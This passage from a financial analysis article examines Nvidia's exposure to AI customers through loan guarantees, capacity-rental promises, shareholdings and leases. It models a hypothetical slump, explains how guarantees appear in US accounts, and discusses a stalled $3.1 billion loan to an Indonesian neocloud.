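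She gave one concrete example, Ohio, where she said the guarantee applies only once financing, land, power and the purchase of computing equipment are under way. The contract Nvidia published in August already delayed the guarantee until each building was ready for service, though Technopolis News treated the delay as new.

The same article repeats reports that Kress resisted some of Huang's deals and cut the Ohio guarantee from $250 billion to $105 billion. She may have, but most of that reduction is probably because the guarantee covers only about half the site, so the cut is weak evidence of how strict she will be.

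The *Shark Tank* investor Kevin O'Leary went further than Kress, saying "the Bank of Nvidia is closed". Nvidia's latest accounts are too early to confirm that, because they end on October 25, before Huang left. They show that guarantees rose by $9.5 billion in three months, while capacity promises fell from $36 billion to $32 billion. Nvidia's purchases of other companies' shares had already slowed before Kress took over. It spent about $16 billion on them in the quarter, or 14% of its revenue, compared with 24% in the previous six months.

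Nvidia has good reason to be selective while chips are scarce. Suppose a weak customer will buy $10 billion of chips only if Nvidia supports the loan, and Nvidia has a 20% chance of having to pay the full $2.5 billion. The support costs $0.5 billion on average and brings in $7.1 billion of gross profit, so Nvidia should offer it. But if another customer would have paid cash for the same chips, the support adds no profit and still costs $0.5 billion on average. By that reasoning, Nvidia should turn down weak borrowers during a shortage and support them when sales slow, which is also when their loans are riskiest.

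Strict selection also limits what the plan can achieve, because a laboratory with the reliable income, site and electricity to be a good candidate for Nvidia's support might have been able to borrow from investors without it.

### Adding up Nvidia's exposure

Nvidia's guarantees reached a maximum of $118 billion on October 25, according to International Business Times' *Nvidia's AI Financing Guarantees Hit $118 Billion* (2026). Ohio accounts for up to $105 billion of that. The rest nearly quadrupled, from $3.5 billion in July to $13 billion.

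The table adds Nvidia's other exposure to customers and their projects, using July figures where October figures are not available. The last column is based on a hypothetical severe slump after all the Ohio buildings have opened. In this scenario, every guaranteed tenant defaults and Nvidia has to pay 60% of the maximum. Nvidia also has no use for half of the capacity it rents, its shareholdings lose 60% of their value, and it loses half of what it owes on the leases.

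| Exposure | Amount, $ billion | Date | Loss in the slump, $ billion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Guarantees | 118 | October | 71 |
| Promises to rent capacity | 32 | October | 16 |
| Shares in other companies | 99 | July | 59 |
| Commitments to buy more shares | 25 | July | 15 |
| Data center leases it expects to pass on | 20 | July | 10 |
| Total | 294 | | 171 |

The total is approximate. Nvidia bought about $16 billion of shares after July, and if none of that came out of the $25 billion it had already committed, the total would be about $310 billion. But some of the shares are in companies, such as Intel, that are not mainly customers. The table leaves out customers' unpaid bills ($63.1 billion in July), most of which were ordinary invoices. It includes no customer loans because Kress said in August that Nvidia was not making any.

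GfxSpeak's *Nvidia reports Q2’26–FY’27 earnings* lists $29 billion of "cloud agreements" in July, less than the $36 billion that Nvidia had promised to AI clouds by then. The smaller figure may refer to separate contracts for computing that Nvidia rents for its own use. If so, some of that money also goes to Nvidia's customers, and the total above is too low.

Other published totals include different items. The Information's *Nvidia Has Put More Than $170 Billion on the Line for Neoclouds* called Nvidia "something of a central bank" for companies that expand the market for its chips. Parekh divides the article's total into $164.5 billion of guarantees and other commitments in July and more than $7 billion of investments in AI clouds. The $164.5 billion equals the sum of the July guarantees, capacity promises and leases. Most of it is for Ohio, where the tenant is OpenAI rather than a neocloud,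 so the headline overstates Nvidia's exposure to neoclouds.

*Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (Shilov, 2026) gives a much larger figure of $540 billion for commitments to suppliers and customers in October. Of that, $390 billion is for supplies and manufacturing capacity, and the remaining $150 billion matches the guarantees and capacity promises in the table. The supply commitments don't finance customers, but they had grown by $111 billion in three months, far more than all of Nvidia's support for customers had.

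Nvidia earned net income of $65.3 billion in the October quarter. (The $64.9 billion in some press reports appears to be an adjusted figure.) The $294 billion total equals about four and a half quarters of profit at that rate, and about five times the $56.6 billion of cash and debt securities Nvidia held in July. Nvidia has already paid for the $99 billion of shares, and the other two-thirds of the total consists of promises.

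In the imagined slump, Nvidia would lose $171 billion, or about 2.6 quarters of profit at the October rate of $65 billion a quarter. Of this, $59 billion would be a fall in the value of shares it already owned. The other $112 billion would mostly be cash, spread over several years. Nvidia could probably survive that, but it would also be earning less and would owe its suppliers.

If the slump came in 2027, before any Ohio building had opened, Nvidia would lose at most about $8 billion on its guarantees instead of $71 billion. Its total loss would be about $108 billion, mostly on its shareholdings. The risk from the guarantees will grow as OpenAI moves into the buildings, even if Nvidia signs no more guarantees.

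### How a guarantee appears in the accounts

A lender records a $10 billion loan on its balance sheet as a $10 billion asset, but a company that guarantees a loan of that size records a much smaller amount. US accounting rules generally require the guarantor to record a liability equal to the guarantee's value when it is issued, which is roughly what an independent company would charge to provide it. The guarantor must also allow for expected losses and disclose, in the notes to its accounts, the most it could have to pay.

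Suppose Nvidia guarantees up to $10 billion of a neocloud's rent, and an independent company would charge $300 million for the same guarantee. The table shows how the guarantee might develop. It leaves out interest and any separate allowance for losses.

| Stage | Liability on the balance sheet | Maximum in the notes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nvidia signs | $0.3 billion | $10 billion |
| The neocloud has paid half its rent | $0.15 billion | $5 billion |
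| The neocloud is about to fail, and Nvidia expects to pay $2 billion | $2 billion | $5 billion |

If the neocloud gives Nvidia $300 million of warrants in return, Nvidia records them as an asset that offsets its $300 million liability for the guarantee, so it has no profit or loss at the start. It gradually turns the liability into income as the neocloud pays its rent and the risk shrinks. In the last row, Nvidia records a loss of $1.85 billion, the difference between the $2 billion it expects to pay and the $0.15 billion already on its books. The balance sheet shows little sign of the guarantee until the customer is in trouble.

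A promise to rent capacity is even less visible. It is mainly a future purchase, so Nvidia discloses it among its commitments and records the cost when it uses the capacity or has to pay for it. Shareholdings appear on the balance sheet in full, and changes in their value affect reported profit. Investors can therefore see the shares more easily than the other two kinds of support, although the guarantees are larger.

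The $118 billion maximum is a poor estimate of what Nvidia will pay. By October 25, Nvidia had paid nothing under its guarantees, according to EconoTimes. The whole amount also may not be in force at once. If the nine Ohio buildings opened six months apart, the earlier guarantees would have shrunk by the time the last building opened. Assuming each building had an equal share of the $105 billion and each guarantee shrank evenly over 20 years, the Ohio total would peak at about $94.5 billion.

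Nvidia pays only if a tenant defaults and the landlord cannot recover enough elsewhere. The invented odds used earlier for Ohio gave an expected loss of 5.2% of the guaranteed amount. The same rate on all $118 billion would be about $6 billion, or less than a tenth of one quarter's profit.

That $6 billion average is also misleading, because nearly nine-tenths of the maximum depends on OpenAI. An insurer with thousands of unrelated customers can expect losses close to the average, but Nvidia will probably pay either nothing in Ohio or a very large sum. If OpenAI failed in a slump with every building open, and Nvidia had to pay 60% of the cap, the bill would be $63 billion, almost all of a quarter's profit. A lender relying on Nvidia's guarantee has to consider that outcome more than the average.

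### A stalled loan in Indonesia

In early December, the press reported that a $3.1 billion loan to an Indonesian neocloud had stalled because Nvidia had not signed a promise to take the company's unsold capacity. The loan does not appear to be part of the $500 billion plan. Nvidia was already making such promises to AI clouds before it announced the plan, which instead offers a promise about the value of used chips. Even if the loan were part of the plan, it would be less than 1% of the target.

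A hypothetical example shows why a lender might wait for the signature before making a loan of this size. At 8% over five years, the neocloud would owe about $780 million a year. Suppose its data center costs $250 million a year to run and earns $1.2 billion a year in rent when full. Without Nvidia, the neocloud has to rent out about 86% of its capacity to cover its running costs and loan payments. If Nvidia agrees to rent any unused capacity at 80% of the usual price, the neocloud can cover both with only about 28% rented to other customers.

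Kress had said that Nvidia's support for Ohio depends on financing being under way. If Nvidia applied the same rule to neoclouds, the lender could be waiting for Nvidia's promise while Nvidia waited for the loan. Companies usually solve this by signing all the contracts on the same day, each conditional on the others. The delay in Indonesia may mean only that the paperwork was unfinished, or that Nvidia had begun to doubt the borrower. In either case, the lender was not willing to rely on the neocloud's customers and chips alone.
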